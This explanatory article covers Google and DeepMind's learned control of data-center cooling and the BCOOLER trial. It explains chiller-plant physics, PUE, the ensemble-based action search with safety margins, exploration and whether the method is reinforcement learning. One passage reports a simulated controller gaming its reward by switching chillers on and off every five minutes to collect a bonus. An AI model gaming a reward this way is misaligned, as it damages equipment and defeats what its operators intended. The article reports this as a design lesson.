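# Google's autonomous data-center cooling: learned control of physical plant, its safeguards and its record

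## Cooling plant, efficiency measures and learned control

Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and a data center needs machinery to carry that heat outdoors. By 2018 a learned control system that Google developed with DeepMind, its artificial-intelligence laboratory, was running part of that machinery at several Google sites. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would change energy use. It then sends the site the combination with the lowest predicted use that also meets a set of safety constraints. The fullest account of the method is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which reports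 a trial of a similar algorithm, BCOOLER, by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls supplier Trane at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Both algorithms control much the same kind of plant.

### From the server to the outside air

Each row of server racks has a cold aisle on one side and a hot aisle on the other. Servers draw in air from the cold aisle and release it into the hot aisle 10°F to more than 40°F warmer, according to the *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* from NREL, a US national laboratory. An air handler, a fan unit with a water-filled coil, draws in the hot air, cools it against the coil and blows it back into the cold aisle. Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe this loop on the server floor of a large Google data center with many dozens of air handlers in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*.

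The chilled-water loop carries heat from the coil to the chiller plant, which consists of the chillers, cooling towers and pumps that cool the water and reject its heat outdoors. A chiller is a large refrigeration machine in which a refrigerant evaporates and absorbs heat from the chilled water. A compressor then raises the pressure of the vapor, which condenses at a higher temperature and releases the heat into a second circuit, the condenser loop. The two loops exchange heat but no water, as Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a plant simulator that DeepMind built.

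Pumps push the warmed condenser water to the cooling towers, where fans blow outside air across it and a little of it evaporates. Evaporation cools the water that remains, down to a floor that engineers call the wet-bulb temperature: the lowest temperature water can reach by evaporation alone, which is lower in dry air than in humid air. In simplified form, the simulator's equation for the water leaving a tower is

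T_out = T_in − η × (T_in − T_wb)

where T_wb is the wet-bulb temperature and η is a fraction that depends on the speeds of the pumps and fans. If water enters at 85°F, the wet-bulb temperature is 65°F and η is one half, the water leaves at 75°F. Pushing η toward one takes more and more fan power for each further degree.

When the compressors run, the plant is in mechanical cooling. In cool or dry weather, the towers alone can make water cold enough to cool the chilled-water loop through a heat exchanger, with the compressors off. This is called free cooling, though the fans and pumps still draw power. NREL considers it best suited to climates where the wet-bulb temperature stays below 55°F for at least 3,000 hours a year. The heat exchanger can also remove part of the heat and leave the rest to the chillers. *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) describes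 a Google site where the chillers started only once the towers had reached full capacity.

### Why the machines trade power against one another

The power that a fan or pump draws rises with the cube of its speed. Two identical towers at half speed move as much air as one at full speed, but each draws an eighth of the power, so the pair draws a quarter. Running more towers, more slowly, therefore saves energy. Chillers behave differently, because their efficiency falls at light load. In the data that Luo and colleagues plot for mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons and less than one at 800 tons. (A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW of heat removed.)

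Towers and chillers also affect each other. Slower tower fans use less power but send warmer water back to the condenser, so the compressor has to lift heat to a higher temperature. Faster fans do the reverse. The best balance depends on the load, the outdoor temperature and humidity, and how many machines are running.

There is a similar trade-off between chillers and pumps. Warmer chilled water reduces the chiller's work and lengthens the season for free cooling, but it absorbs less heat per gallon. In the plant model from *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (Guo and Barooah, 2025), the most heat a coil can absorb is proportional to the water flow multiplied by the gap between the supply temperature and the highest allowed return temperature. If the return water may reach 59°F, raising the supply from 45°F to 52°F halves the gap, so carrying the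 same maximum load takes twice the flow and, by the cube law, about eight times the pump power. At light load, when the coil has spare capacity, the warmer water may need almost no extra pump power.

### The control hierarchy

The lowest level of control consists of feedback loops that each control a single piece of equipment. Each loop tracks a setpoint, a target value such as a water temperature. If a chiller's setpoint is 44°F and its sensor reads 46°F, the controller speeds up the compressor until the reading falls to 44°F. Most such loops use proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which computes the correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A loop can hold its setpoint only within the capacity of its machine. In Guo and Barooah's coil model, for example, the coil delivers only its maximum cooling once the heat load exceeds what the chilled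 water can absorb.

The rule-based controller sits above the loops and decides which machines run and what setpoints they track. Engineers write its logic, called the sequence of operations, by hand. The controller normally runs on the local control system, the on-site building management system that checks commands and passes them to the equipment. Lazic and colleagues studied a Google server floor where air-side control has the same layers. Each air handler has its own PID controller, and because these act independently, some units can end up nearly idle while others run at full capacity to compensate. Supervisory software rebalances them using rules of thumb.

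A learned supervisor takes over the choice of setpoints and leaves the loops beneath it in place. At one of the two commercial facilities BCOOLER's output had twelve parts:

- a water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40°F and 52°F
- the cooling-tower water temperature, the condenser-water flow and the pressure difference that drives the chilled water
- how many chillers, towers, condenser-water pumps and chilled-water pumps to run
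- how many chillers to use for free cooling, and the chilled-water temperature in that mode

The list omits the compressor's speed because the chiller's own loop still sets it. Gamble and Gao give no such list for Google's data centers. Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER controls the number of chillers and pumps in addition to what the data-center system controlled, which suggests that the list for the data centers would be shorter.

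### Why fixed rules leave energy unsaved

The trade-offs described above are hard to capture in hand-written rules. In Gao's example, changing the cold-aisle temperature setpoint shifts the load on chillers, towers, heat exchangers and pumps together. The efficiency of each responds nonlinearly, so standard engineering formulas often predict the result badly. Operators can't find the best combination of settings by trial either, because a live site has too many combinations and its load and weather keep changing. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, add that nobody can write a rule for every operating scenario and that a model tuned to one data center may not fit another.

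Plants also change over time. Mineral scale and dirt build up on heat-exchanger surfaces over months, cleaning restores a chiller's efficiency at once, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. A control rule that suited the plant in spring may be slightly wrong by autumn. Lazic and colleagues describe most existing controllers as simple, somewhat conservative and hand-tuned to a particular layout. Conservative control is reasonable when an overheated server costs far more than a wasted kilowatt-hour, but the safety margin wastes energy whenever the site does not need it.

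All of these accounts come from people who were building a replacement for the rules, and "fixed" overstates how rigid rules have to be. NREL recommends control sequences that adjust setpoints as conditions change, for instance by raising the chilled-water temperature at low load or changing the condenser-water temperature. A well-tuned rule-based controller already achieves part of the available saving. How much more a learned supervisor can save depends on the site and on how good its rules were.

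### PUE, PUE overhead and kW/ton

Engineers use several measures of cooling efficiency, and the same improvement looks very different in each. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. PUE overhead is the part of that ratio above one, which covers cooling, electrical losses, lighting and other non-computing uses. The third measure, kW/ton, covers the cooling system alone. The PUE figures in the table come from Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* and are the latest twelve-month average for its large data centers. The kW/ton figures are illustrative.

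| Measure | Definition | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | total building energy ÷ computing energy | 109 kWh ÷ 100 kWh = 1.09 |
| PUE overhead | PUE − 1 | 1.09 − 1 = 0.09 |
| kW/ton | cooling power ÷ cooling delivered | 600 kW ÷ 1,000 tons = 0.6 |

Lower is better for all three. NREL rates 0.8 kW/ton as good practice and 0.6 as better. Google compares its PUE of 1.09 with an industry average of 1.56 and concludes that it uses about 84 percent less overhead energy per unit of computing. That percentage compares only the overhead portions of the two PUEs, 0.09 and 0.56. At a PUE of 1.09, all overhead, including cooling, makes up about 8 percent of the building's energy, so eliminating cooling energy entirely could not cut the total by more than that.

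Gao points out that PUE is a ratio and does not indicate total energy use. Server fans count as computing equipment, and they speed up when the incoming air gets warmer. In NREL's example, raising the inlet air from 77°F to 91°F could make them run 30 percent faster, which more than doubles their power. The extra energy enlarges the denominator, so PUE can improve while the servers use more energy. NREL adds that in most cases the cooling savings are much larger than the extra fan energy. PUE also varies with the weather. Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, recorded 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.11 in the fourth.

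### Reinforcement-learning terms, applied to cooling

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions over time to collect the most reward. Luo and colleagues describe the cooling problem in its standard terms. The **state** is the set of current readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. BCOOLER used 50 readings. An **action** is a full set of choices for the plant, such as the twelve values listed earlier. The **reward** is the negative of the energy the chiller plant uses in the next five minutes, so a plant that draws 600 kW uses 50 kWh and earns −50.

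A **policy** is any procedure that maps states to actions. The rule-based controller is already a policy, one that engineers wrote by hand. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that follow, often giving later ones less weight:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With energy as the only reward, the highest possible return is zero, and a policy could reach it by switching the plant off. The formulation therefore needs constraints on temperatures and other readings alongside the reward.

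The **action-value function**, written Q(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. For example, if the controller lowers the cooling-tower setpoint by two degrees on a humid afternoon, the tower fans immediately draw more power, and the compressors draw less as colder water reaches them. Q expresses the combined result as a single number. A controller with a good estimate of Q can compare candidate actions without trying each one on the plant. In BCOOLER, the learned function also predicts sensor readings, so the controller can compare actions by the resulting temperatures as well as by energy use.

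Gao's 2014 paper described a neural network that predicted PUE but did not choose how to run the plant. The network had five hidden layers of 50 nodes each and took 19 inputs, including server load, the number of chillers and towers running, two temperature setpoints and the weather. Gao trained and tested it on 184,435 samples taken at five-minute intervals, about two years of operation, and reported an average error of 0.004. That figure probably understates the model's error on new data, because Gao shuffled the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, so many test samples were nearly identical to training samples recorded minutes apart from them. People decided how to run the plant by varying one input at a time to see how the predicted PUE changed, or by comparing whole plant configurations in simulation before changing any equipment.

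Google released that paper on May 28, 2014. The work began as a "20 percent project", Google's name for work outside an employee's official job (Kava 2014, *Better data centers through machine learning*). On July 20, 2016, Evans and Gao announced the DeepMind system that recommended settings to operators, and on August 17, 2018, Gamble and Gao announced that its successor was controlling the cooling directly. Gao left in 2019 to found Phaidra with Veda Panneershelvam, an engineer on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Katie Hoffman, a specialist in industrial controls (Phaidra, *Built on operational expertise*). The BCOOLER paper, released in 2022, presents data from a trial that ran between July and November 2021.

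## How the learned controller picks an action

Google and DeepMind have described their own data-center controller only in outline. BCOOLER's designers published its formulas, so a reader can follow one of its decisions from sensor readings to command.

### Google's own system

The 2016 system used three ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained separately to make the same prediction. Evans and Gao trained the first ensemble to predict average future PUE, and the other two to predict the data center's temperature and pressure over the next hour. The PUE ensemble produced recommended settings, and the other two simulated the effects of those settings to check that the plant would stay within its operating limits.

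*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, describes the selection process in more detail. The software divides each continuous setting into steps, so that a valve position between 0 and 1 becomes 21 values spaced 0.05 apart. It then lists every combination of values, such as a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a bypass valve at 27 degrees, a condenser pump at 500 rpm and ten cooling units running. The temperature and pressure models eliminate combinations they predict will break a limit. About ten networks, each trained on a different random sample of past data, then predict the PUE of the rest. In normal use, the software ranks combinations by the average prediction plus a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation, which penalizes combinations for which the predictions vary more. To explore,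 it subtracts that multiple instead. The patent also covers many variants, including versions that minimize water use or the electricity bill. It is good evidence of what DeepMind had designed by early 2017, but weaker evidence of what Google ran.

Gamble and Gao write that the 2018 system had billions of potential actions, calculated its confidence in each one, and dropped those with low confidence. They do not explain how it measured confidence, what the cut-off was, or how it searched billions of actions in the time available.

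Accounts also differ on how many settings the system could adjust. In July 2016 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told Bloomberg that it controlled "about 120 variables", including fans, cooling systems and windows (reprinted by Data Center Knowledge as *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI*, 2016). Two years later Lazic and colleagues at Google named only two kinds of setting, the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the chilled-water injection setpoint.

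The second account probably describes an older experiment, so it need not conflict with a claim about the 2016 system. Lazic and colleagues attribute the work to DeepMind, but they cite Gao's 2014 paper as the source. In one of that paper's examples, staff at a Google site raised the same two setpoints to make the water supplied to the server floor 3°F warmer. The model had predicted that PUE would fall by about 0.005, and during three weeks of operation it fell by that much when the towers were cooling without the chillers.

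It is less clear what the figure of 120 counts. It may be the number of settings on individual machines, or it may include readings that the system only observed. The figure of "billions" suggests far fewer settings, because seven settings with 21 values each give about 1.8 billion combinations, while 120 settings with only two values each give more than 10³⁶. The patent lists five kinds of setting for a cooling system: tower temperatures, bypass-valve positions, condenser-pump speeds, the number of cooling units running and a water-pressure difference. A system that used a handful of settings like these to adjust groups of machines together would fit the 2018 description. This is an inference from arithmetic, and Google may have narrowed the search in some other way before counting.

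### From 62 inputs to 25 predictions

BCOOLER starts each decision with 50 sensor readings, which Luo and colleagues selected from the 176 available. For each action it considers, it feeds the 50 readings and the action's 12 values into the action-value function, which returns 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 correspond to observation constraints, which are limits on later sensor readings, such as a maximum of 45°F for the water supplied to the building. The network predicts the highest reading over the same 15 minutes if the limit is a maximum, and the lowest if it is a minimum.

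Different predictions need different inputs. The flow of water through a pump depends mainly on the flow setpoint and a few nearby readings, while the plant's power depends on almost every action. The designers therefore split the network into branches, each of which receives only the inputs that matter for its group of predictions. The network is very small by current standards. Each branch has one hidden layer that its predictions share and two more for each prediction, with 128 units per layer.

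The networks learn from records of the plant in operation. Each five-minute step supplies one example: the readings, the action, and the power and sensor values that followed. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared error of their predictions, and the system retrains them every day with the latest data added. A site produces only about 300 examples a day, around 10,000 a month or 105,000 a year. A graph that Gamble and Gao published shows the training data for Google's own system growing from roughly 12 million examples in September 2017 to more than 80 million by July 2018, so it must count in a finer unit than one snapshot of one site.

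BCOOLER trains ten networks that have the same structure but different random starting weights, and that receive the examples in different orders. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to diverge where data are scarce. The controller uses the average of the ten predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation as its ensemble uncertainty. The standard deviation measures disagreement, which is not quite the same as error, because networks trained on the same misleading data can agree on a wrong answer.

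### Generating 100,000 candidates

BCOOLER generates a large number of possible actions, tests each against the limits and scores those that pass. Because BCOOLER applies the limits only during this test, a facility manager could lower a maximum temperature from 45°F to 44°F without anyone retraining the networks. Many learned controllers instead use a second network that outputs an action directly, but Luo and colleagues decided against one because they saw no easy way to make its output satisfy every constraint at once.

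Seven of the twelve settings are continuous, and the other five are counts of machines. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there are about 7 million combinations, and the controller has about a minute to decide after fresh readings arrive. To limit the search, the controller builds candidates one setting at a time, checking each new value against the action constraints (the limits on the command itself) before moving to the next. This leaves on the order of 100,000 candidates, and if more remain, the controller keeps a random sample of about that size.

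Most candidates are close to the current settings, but a few are further away. For each continuous setting, the software draws changes from a distribution that gives equal weight to each doubling in size. If the permitted changes to a water temperature ran from 0.5°F to 8°F, a change of between 0.5°F and 1°F would be as likely as one of between 4°F and 8°F. The search can miss the best combination, but at most steps the best action is probably near the previous one, because load and weather seldom change much in five minutes.

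The designers wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to set the number of chillers to run, and left the other settings to the learned model. The number of chillers is one of the most important choices, but the model predicts only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for this decision. Frequent starts and stops wear chillers out, and one constraint allowed a chiller to switch no more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller would therefore have to predict whether the remaining chillers could carry the load for the next two hours.

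A simulation by some of the same DeepMind researchers shows what can happen without such a division. In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) let a single learned controller switch two simulated chillers at any five-minute step. Its reward included a bonus for dividing running time evenly between them, and it collected the bonus by turning them on and off every five minutes, which would damage real chillers. The researchers tried penalizing frequent switching, but the controllers then had trouble learning anything useful. A two-level controller, in which one part switched chillers and then handed over to the other for up to four hours, scored slightly lower on the reward but used 10 percent less energy. Both of its levels were learned, whereas BCOOLER's upper level is a hand-written rule.

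### Choosing among the candidates

For each candidate a, write μ_E(a) for the average of the ten power predictions and σ_E(a) for their standard deviation. Write μ_c(a) and σ_c(a) for the same quantities for a constrained sensor reading with upper limit u. The controller first discards every candidate that fails the test

μ_c(a) + α σ_c(a) ≤ u

for any observation constraint. For lower limits the signs reverse. The weight α sets how much caution the controller applies for a given amount of disagreement, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1. A candidate therefore has to clear the limit by at least one standard deviation.

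At 95 percent of steps the controller exploits what the model has learned, and picks the remaining candidate with the lowest value of

μ_E(a) + α σ_E(a)

An action about which the networks disagree has to promise a larger saving to win. At the other 5 percent of steps, which the software selects at random, the controller explores. The sign of the uncertainty term changes, so each candidate's score becomes

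score(a) = −μ_E(a) + α σ_E(a)

and the controller draws an action at random with probability

P(a) = exp(β · score(a)) / Σ exp(β · score(b))

where the sum runs over all the remaining candidates b and β is 0.01. Low predicted power and high uncertainty both make an action more likely. With 288 five-minute steps in a day, a full day of AI control includes about 14 exploratory actions on average.

An invented example with three candidates shows how the rules interact. The supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and α is 1.

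| Action | Predicted power | Predicted peak temperature | Temperature test | Normal score (lower wins) | Power minus uncertainty, for exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 10 kW | 44.0 ± 0.5°F | 44.5°F, passes | 510 | 490 |
| B | 480 ± 15 kW | 44.7 ± 0.6°F | 45.3°F, fails | – | – |
| C | 490 ± 40 kW | 44.2 ± 0.5°F | 44.7°F, passes | 530 | 450 |

B has the lowest predicted power, and its predicted temperature is within the limit. The controller discards it because adding the uncertainty takes the temperature over 45°F. In normal use it then chooses A. C's average predicted power is 10 kW lower than A's, but the networks' predictions for C vary too much. If B's predictions are right, the controller is giving up a 20 kW saving to keep the safety margin.

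When the controller explores, it favors C. Luo and colleagues do not give the units of the scores. If they are kilowatts, C's chance is about 60 percent and A's about 40, because with β at 0.01 an action needs an advantage of about 69 kW to become twice as likely as another. Luo and colleagues normalize the quantities that the networks learn to predict. If the scores are normalized too, the choice favors C even less, and all the actions that pass the temperature test are almost equally likely.

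Exploration can change later decisions. Suppose a few trials of C leave its average at 490 kW but reduce the uncertainty from 40 to 10. Its normal score falls from 530 to 500, and C replaces A as the usual choice. If the trials instead show that C uses 520 kW, they provide reliable evidence for avoiding it. Without trials, the controller might never choose C, even if it were the better action.

### When the model ignored the actions

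The procedure depends on the model correctly predicting the effect of each action, which early versions of BCOOLER often failed to do. The first training data came from less than a year of operation under the rule-based controller, which always gives the same output under the same conditions. Many of its settings never changed. A network can predict power quite well in such data from the load and the weather alone, so training does not force it to learn what the settings do. When Luo and colleagues changed the number of chillers in the input from two to one, the predicted energy use stayed the same.

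A controller with such a model has no sound basis for choosing, because every candidate action gets nearly the same score and small accidents of training determine which one ranks highest. The usual checks don't reveal this problem, since the model's average error on past data is low. The ensemble may not reveal it either. If all ten networks have learned to ignore an action, they will make the same error, and the controller will treat their agreement as a sign that the prediction is reliable.

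Lazic and colleagues ran into a related problem while training a model to control fans and water valves on the server floor of a Google data center. The existing controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the water entering it. A model trained on their logs could learn that offset and miss the effect of the valves. The researchers trained one model on a week of these logs and another on three hours of deliberately varied operation, then used each to control the floor for about a day. The first model had 56 times as much data, but under similar conditions its controller cost about 7 percent more in fan power and water.

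The BCOOLER team first built a set of tests to detect the problem. An engineer takes a recorded moment, changes one action while holding everything else fixed, and compares the change in the model's prediction with the expected change. One test moves a chiller setpoint half a degree up or down from 42°F. The team derived a few dozen expected relationships from experts and past data, and combined the test results into one overall score. That score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. The tests only measure agreement with what engineers already know or can extract from the records, so they can't confirm a relationship that nobody has identified yet.

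Next, the team reduced the number of inputs. For each group of predictions, they started with the few actions that directly affect the result, then added a handful of sensor readings that were informative but unlikely to mask the actions' effects. With fewer readings, the network was less able to predict the outcome without using the actions. This sometimes increased prediction error, which the team accepted in order to get a model that responded correctly to changes in the settings.

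The model still could not learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total energy, even though these pumps draw a lot of power. The team then trained it only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, discarding about ten times as many records from the rule-based controller. Luo and colleagues suspect that settings and conditions moved together too closely in the old data. If a rule always starts a second pump when the load rises, for example, a model trained on those records cannot separate the energy the pump uses from the energy the load requires.

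This last fix requires first running the plant with a weaker model. BCOOLER had to control the building to collect the data it needed to improve, and the facility managers expected it to perform as well as the existing rules within a few weeks.

By the end of the trial, the model appeared to have learned real effects. The rule-based controller kept the same condenser-water setpoint in all the conditions that Luo and colleagues compared. BCOOLER usually chose a lower one, and total power was lower at the lower settings. The cooling towers used more power, but the chillers saved more than that increase. Gao's earlier experiment saved energy by making the tower water warmer, but the chillers were off, so there was no compressor to benefit from colder water. A good controller therefore has to raise the setpoint in some conditions and lower it in others.

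BCOOLER also learned to correct for a faulty sensor. The 45°F limit applied to the supply-water thermometer, but a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a supply reading of only 43°F. The controller set the chiller to 47°F instead, which brought the supply reading to 45°F and avoided unnecessary cooling. It learned this from data on which supply readings followed which setpoints, without any information about calibration.

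How much each fix contributed is unknown. Luo and colleagues ran no ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to measure its effect. Weather, load and equipment kept changing, so a fair comparison would have required running each version for longer than the trial allowed. They did compare models on the sensitivity tests, where the version with separate branches and selected inputs did better than the standard one, but they did not compare the models' energy use on the real plant. They also did not test the plant without the uncertainty penalty or exploration, so it is unknown whether BCOOLER would have saved as much energy without them.

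### Exploration on a working plant

Luo and colleagues describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers, but its exploratory steps are hard to reconcile with Gamble and Gao's 2018 description of Google's system. BCOOLER sometimes picks an action partly because its networks disagree about it. Gamble and Gao list uncertainty estimation among the safety mechanisms of Google's system, meant to ensure that it implements only high-confidence actions.

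The two descriptions would be consistent if "confidence" in 2018 meant confidence that an action was safe. BCOOLER applies its temperature test before it explores, so it removes actions with very uncertain predicted temperatures at every step, exploratory or not. In the example above, C passes the test because the networks' predictions of its temperature are close and only their predictions of its power differ. But Gamble and Gao refer to confidence that an action is "a good action", which would naturally include its energy use. A system that removed every action with uncertain energy use might never try C.

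It is also possible that the 2018 system never explored, or that it had explored earlier and stopped. The patent includes both the cautious and the exploratory ranking, so DeepMind had a method for exploring, but neither company post mentions exploratory actions.

Google allowed deliberate exploration elsewhere in its data centers. In the server-floor experiment, Lazic and colleagues varied fan speeds and valve openings at random for three hours on a floor in commercial use. They kept each control within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how far it could move in each 30-second step. They also tested a controller that had learned from three hours of taking the apparent best action every time, with no random variation. Under similar conditions, it cost about 27 percent more to run than the one that had explored, because it had collected too little information about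 the alternatives.

Unlike BCOOLER's safeguards, a fixed range does not depend on any model being right, but it also rules out settings that would be safe and efficient under particular conditions. BCOOLER can try a wider variety of settings because it predicts the outcome of each action. However, its predictions are least reliable where data are scarce, and exploration tends to lead there. The uncertainty margin partly offsets this because scarce data usually make the networks disagree about temperature as well as power, which makes the test stricter. The margin gives no protection when all ten networks are wrong in the same way.

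*Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different method for a single data-center hall. The learned controller first imitates the existing control using past data. Then, during operation, a separate model of the hall's temperatures checks each action it recommends. If an action looks unsafe, the software searches for the smallest change that would make it safe, whereas BCOOLER would discard the action and choose from those left. Correcting the action keeps the plant closer to the conditions the controller was exploring, but it depends just as heavily on a model. This model is fitted to records of safe operation, then extended to predict unsafe conditions that the records do not contain.

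## Whether the system is reinforcement learning

Luo and colleagues call BCOOLER reinforcement learning and describe its core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centers. But neither company post about the data-center system uses the term, and a 2026 survey does not count that system as an example. The disagreement is partly due to facts that Google has not published and partly about what the term covers, since several different methods read sensors, compare possible settings and pick one.

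### Four methods that look alike

The simplest approach is supervised prediction plus search. A model learns from past records to predict a measured result, such as average PUE over the next hour, from the current readings and a proposed combination of settings. The software then compares many combinations and picks the one with the best predicted result. A method belongs in this category if its training target comes directly from the records and no part of it represents later decisions.

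A controller counts as model-predictive control (MPC) only if it forecasts how the plant's state will evolve and optimizes over a sequence of future actions. Its model predicts the next state from the current state and action, then the state after that, and so on. The controller searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective summed over those steps, applies only the first action, and repeats the calculation at the next step with fresh readings.

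A contextual bandit is a learner that observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action alone, in a problem where actions do not affect future situations. A typical example is a website that picks an advertisement for each new visitor. The site gets no data on what the other advertisements would have earned, so it has to experiment, but its choice for one visitor does not affect who arrives next.

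In multi-step reinforcement learning, actions change later situations, so an action that looks good now can lead to worse results an hour later. The learner estimates the action-value function and uses it to improve its policy. A system meets this description if its learning method credits or blames an action for consequences that arrive through later states and decisions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a practical version of these tests from Horizon, Facebook's platform for running reinforcement learning in its products. Horizon fits a model of next states and rewards to the logged data. If no feature of the state helps predict the next state, the problem has no sequential structure, and a supervised score would work as well. If no feature both responds to the action and predicts the reward, the problem is a bandit. A chiller plant would almost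 certainly pass both checks. The number of chillers running now helps predict the number running in five minutes. It also responds to the controller's choice and strongly affects power. Cooling is therefore a sequential problem, although a controller can still ignore most of the sequence.

More than one of the four descriptions can fit the same system because they concern different things. "Supervised" describes how a model learns, MPC describes how a controller chooses actions, and "bandit" describes the problem. A system that learns a model by trying actions and then plans with that model uses both MPC and reinforcement learning.

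### How Google's system got the label

Hassabis said in a July 2016 Bloomberg story, reprinted by Data Center Knowledge, that the cooling system used a technique similar to that of the DeepMind software that taught itself to play Atari video games. That software, the deep Q-network, is one of the best-known examples of reinforcement learning. TWIML's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage* noted that the company's post did not discuss the control method, and relied on Bloomberg's report to suggest something like a deep Q-network.

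Press coverage became more definite in August 2018, when MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* reported that the algorithm used reinforcement learning, "which learns through trial and error", and that the same approach had led to AlphaGo. The article quotes DeepMind and Google executives on other points but does not attribute this description to them. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind take 2: AI to control Google's data center cooling* (2018) also called the method reinforcement learning, but it repeats the Technology Review headline, so it may not be an independent source.

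The companies' posts give less support. Evans and Gao describe an ensemble of neural networks that learned from historical sensor data. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in the version of the second post that Google published, refer to an "AI agent", a common term in reinforcement learning. But the method they outline predicts future energy use and then searches for the best actions.

DeepMind's patent supports both readings. Evans and colleagues write that the models use "supervised learning algorithms", and in the next sentence that they contain "a reinforcement learning loop" with delayed feedback and a reward signal. The patent's 20 legal claims cover prediction, constraint checks, cautious or exploratory ranking, and retraining on observed results, but none mentions reinforcement learning.

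Lazic and colleagues, also at Google, used a third label, listing Gao's 2014 paper among earlier uses of MPC in building cooling. However, Gao's network only predicted PUE, and people chose the settings.

### BCOOLER's three-step horizon

BCOOLER's return adds up the rewards from three five-minute steps with no discount:

return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂

In practice the network predicts average power over those 15 minutes, which gives the same ranking. If the plant draws 600, 580 and 560 kW in the three steps after an action, the training target for that action is 580 kW.

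The network receives the first action as an input but not the second or third. The policy running the plant at the time chose those, and the 580 includes their effects. The network therefore estimates the energy use that results from taking an action and then letting the earlier policy continue for ten more minutes. In reinforcement learning, this is called the action-value function of the behavior policy, the policy that produced the data. The B in BCOOLER stands for "BVE", or behavior value estimation.

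Luo and colleagues call the overall procedure a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of the current policy and improving the policy by choosing the action with the highest estimated value in each state. BCOOLER's daily retraining is the estimation step, and its search with the retrained networks is the improvement step. The improved policy then runs the plant, and the results enter the next day's training data. BCOOLER therefore influences the data it later learns from, unlike a model that only predicts.

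Textbook policy iteration evaluates the latest policy. BCOOLER matches this procedure only loosely, because it learns from all the suitable data collected so far. After 40 days of AI control, only about one example in 40 would come from the most recent day, so the networks' predictions would mostly reflect a mix of older policies.

The short horizon also brings BCOOLER close to one-step prediction. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, including the deep Q-network, train on a temporal-difference target, which has the general form

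r₀ + γQ(s₁, a₁)

where s₁ is the next state and a₁ is the action the policy would choose there. The second term is itself an estimate of everything that follows. After enough training, a consequence several hours away can change the value of an action now. BCOOLER's target contains only measured power and stops after 15 minutes. However often the daily cycle repeats, energy used in the sixteenth minute never counts toward the value of the action.

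Luo and colleagues had practical reasons for this choice. They thought facility managers would find a fixed horizon easier to understand than a discount factor. Limits on the highest or lowest future reading are hard to express as temporal-difference targets. Such targets would also take a lot of computation, because the search would have to run again to find a₁ for each training example. Off-policy training of this kind is also known to cause problems when a learner works from logged data.

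In daily operation, BCOOLER closely resembles a contextual bandit. The 50 readings are the context, the 12 settings are the action, and the average power over the next 15 minutes is the reward. The controller predicts the reward of each permitted action, usually takes the one with the best prediction, and occasionally explores.

The plant's next readings depend on the action, and each 15-minute reward depends partly on the two actions that follow, so the system is not exactly a bandit. Those later actions probably have little effect on the reward when settings change only slightly between steps. If a setting stays the same for 15 minutes, its three-step value is the power the plant draws while holding it.

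BCOOLER is not MPC in the sense defined above, because it does not forecast the plant's full state or search over sequences of actions. Luo and colleagues instead contrast MPC with reinforcement learning by writing that MPC needs a detailed physics-based model of each building. Many MPC systems do need such a model, but Lazic and colleagues had already run MPC at Google with a model learned entirely from data.

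Calling BCOOLER "reinforcement learning" is defensible because it learns a value function in the formal sense and improves its policy using data from its own control. But it barely meets the many-step test, with only three steps.

### The evidence for Google's data centers

Rawat counts BCOOLER as a field example of reinforcement learning, but will not count Google's data-center system as a confirmed one unless a public primary source shows a reinforcement-learning controller "rather than predictive control". The standard is reasonable, since unsourced press reports that use the term "reinforcement learning" cannot establish how the algorithm works. But Rawat applies it unevenly, because the same passage says that BCOOLER builds on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centers.

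The best evidence for calling the system reinforcement learning is the BCOOLER paper, whose DeepMind and Google authors call BCOOLER's "core RL algorithm" similar to the data-center system's. If the similarity extends to the training target and the daily cycle, anyone who accepts the label for BCOOLER should accept it for the data-center system too. But similar algorithms could still differ in these features. Neither Gamble nor Gao co-wrote the paper, which gives no horizon or training target for the data-center system.

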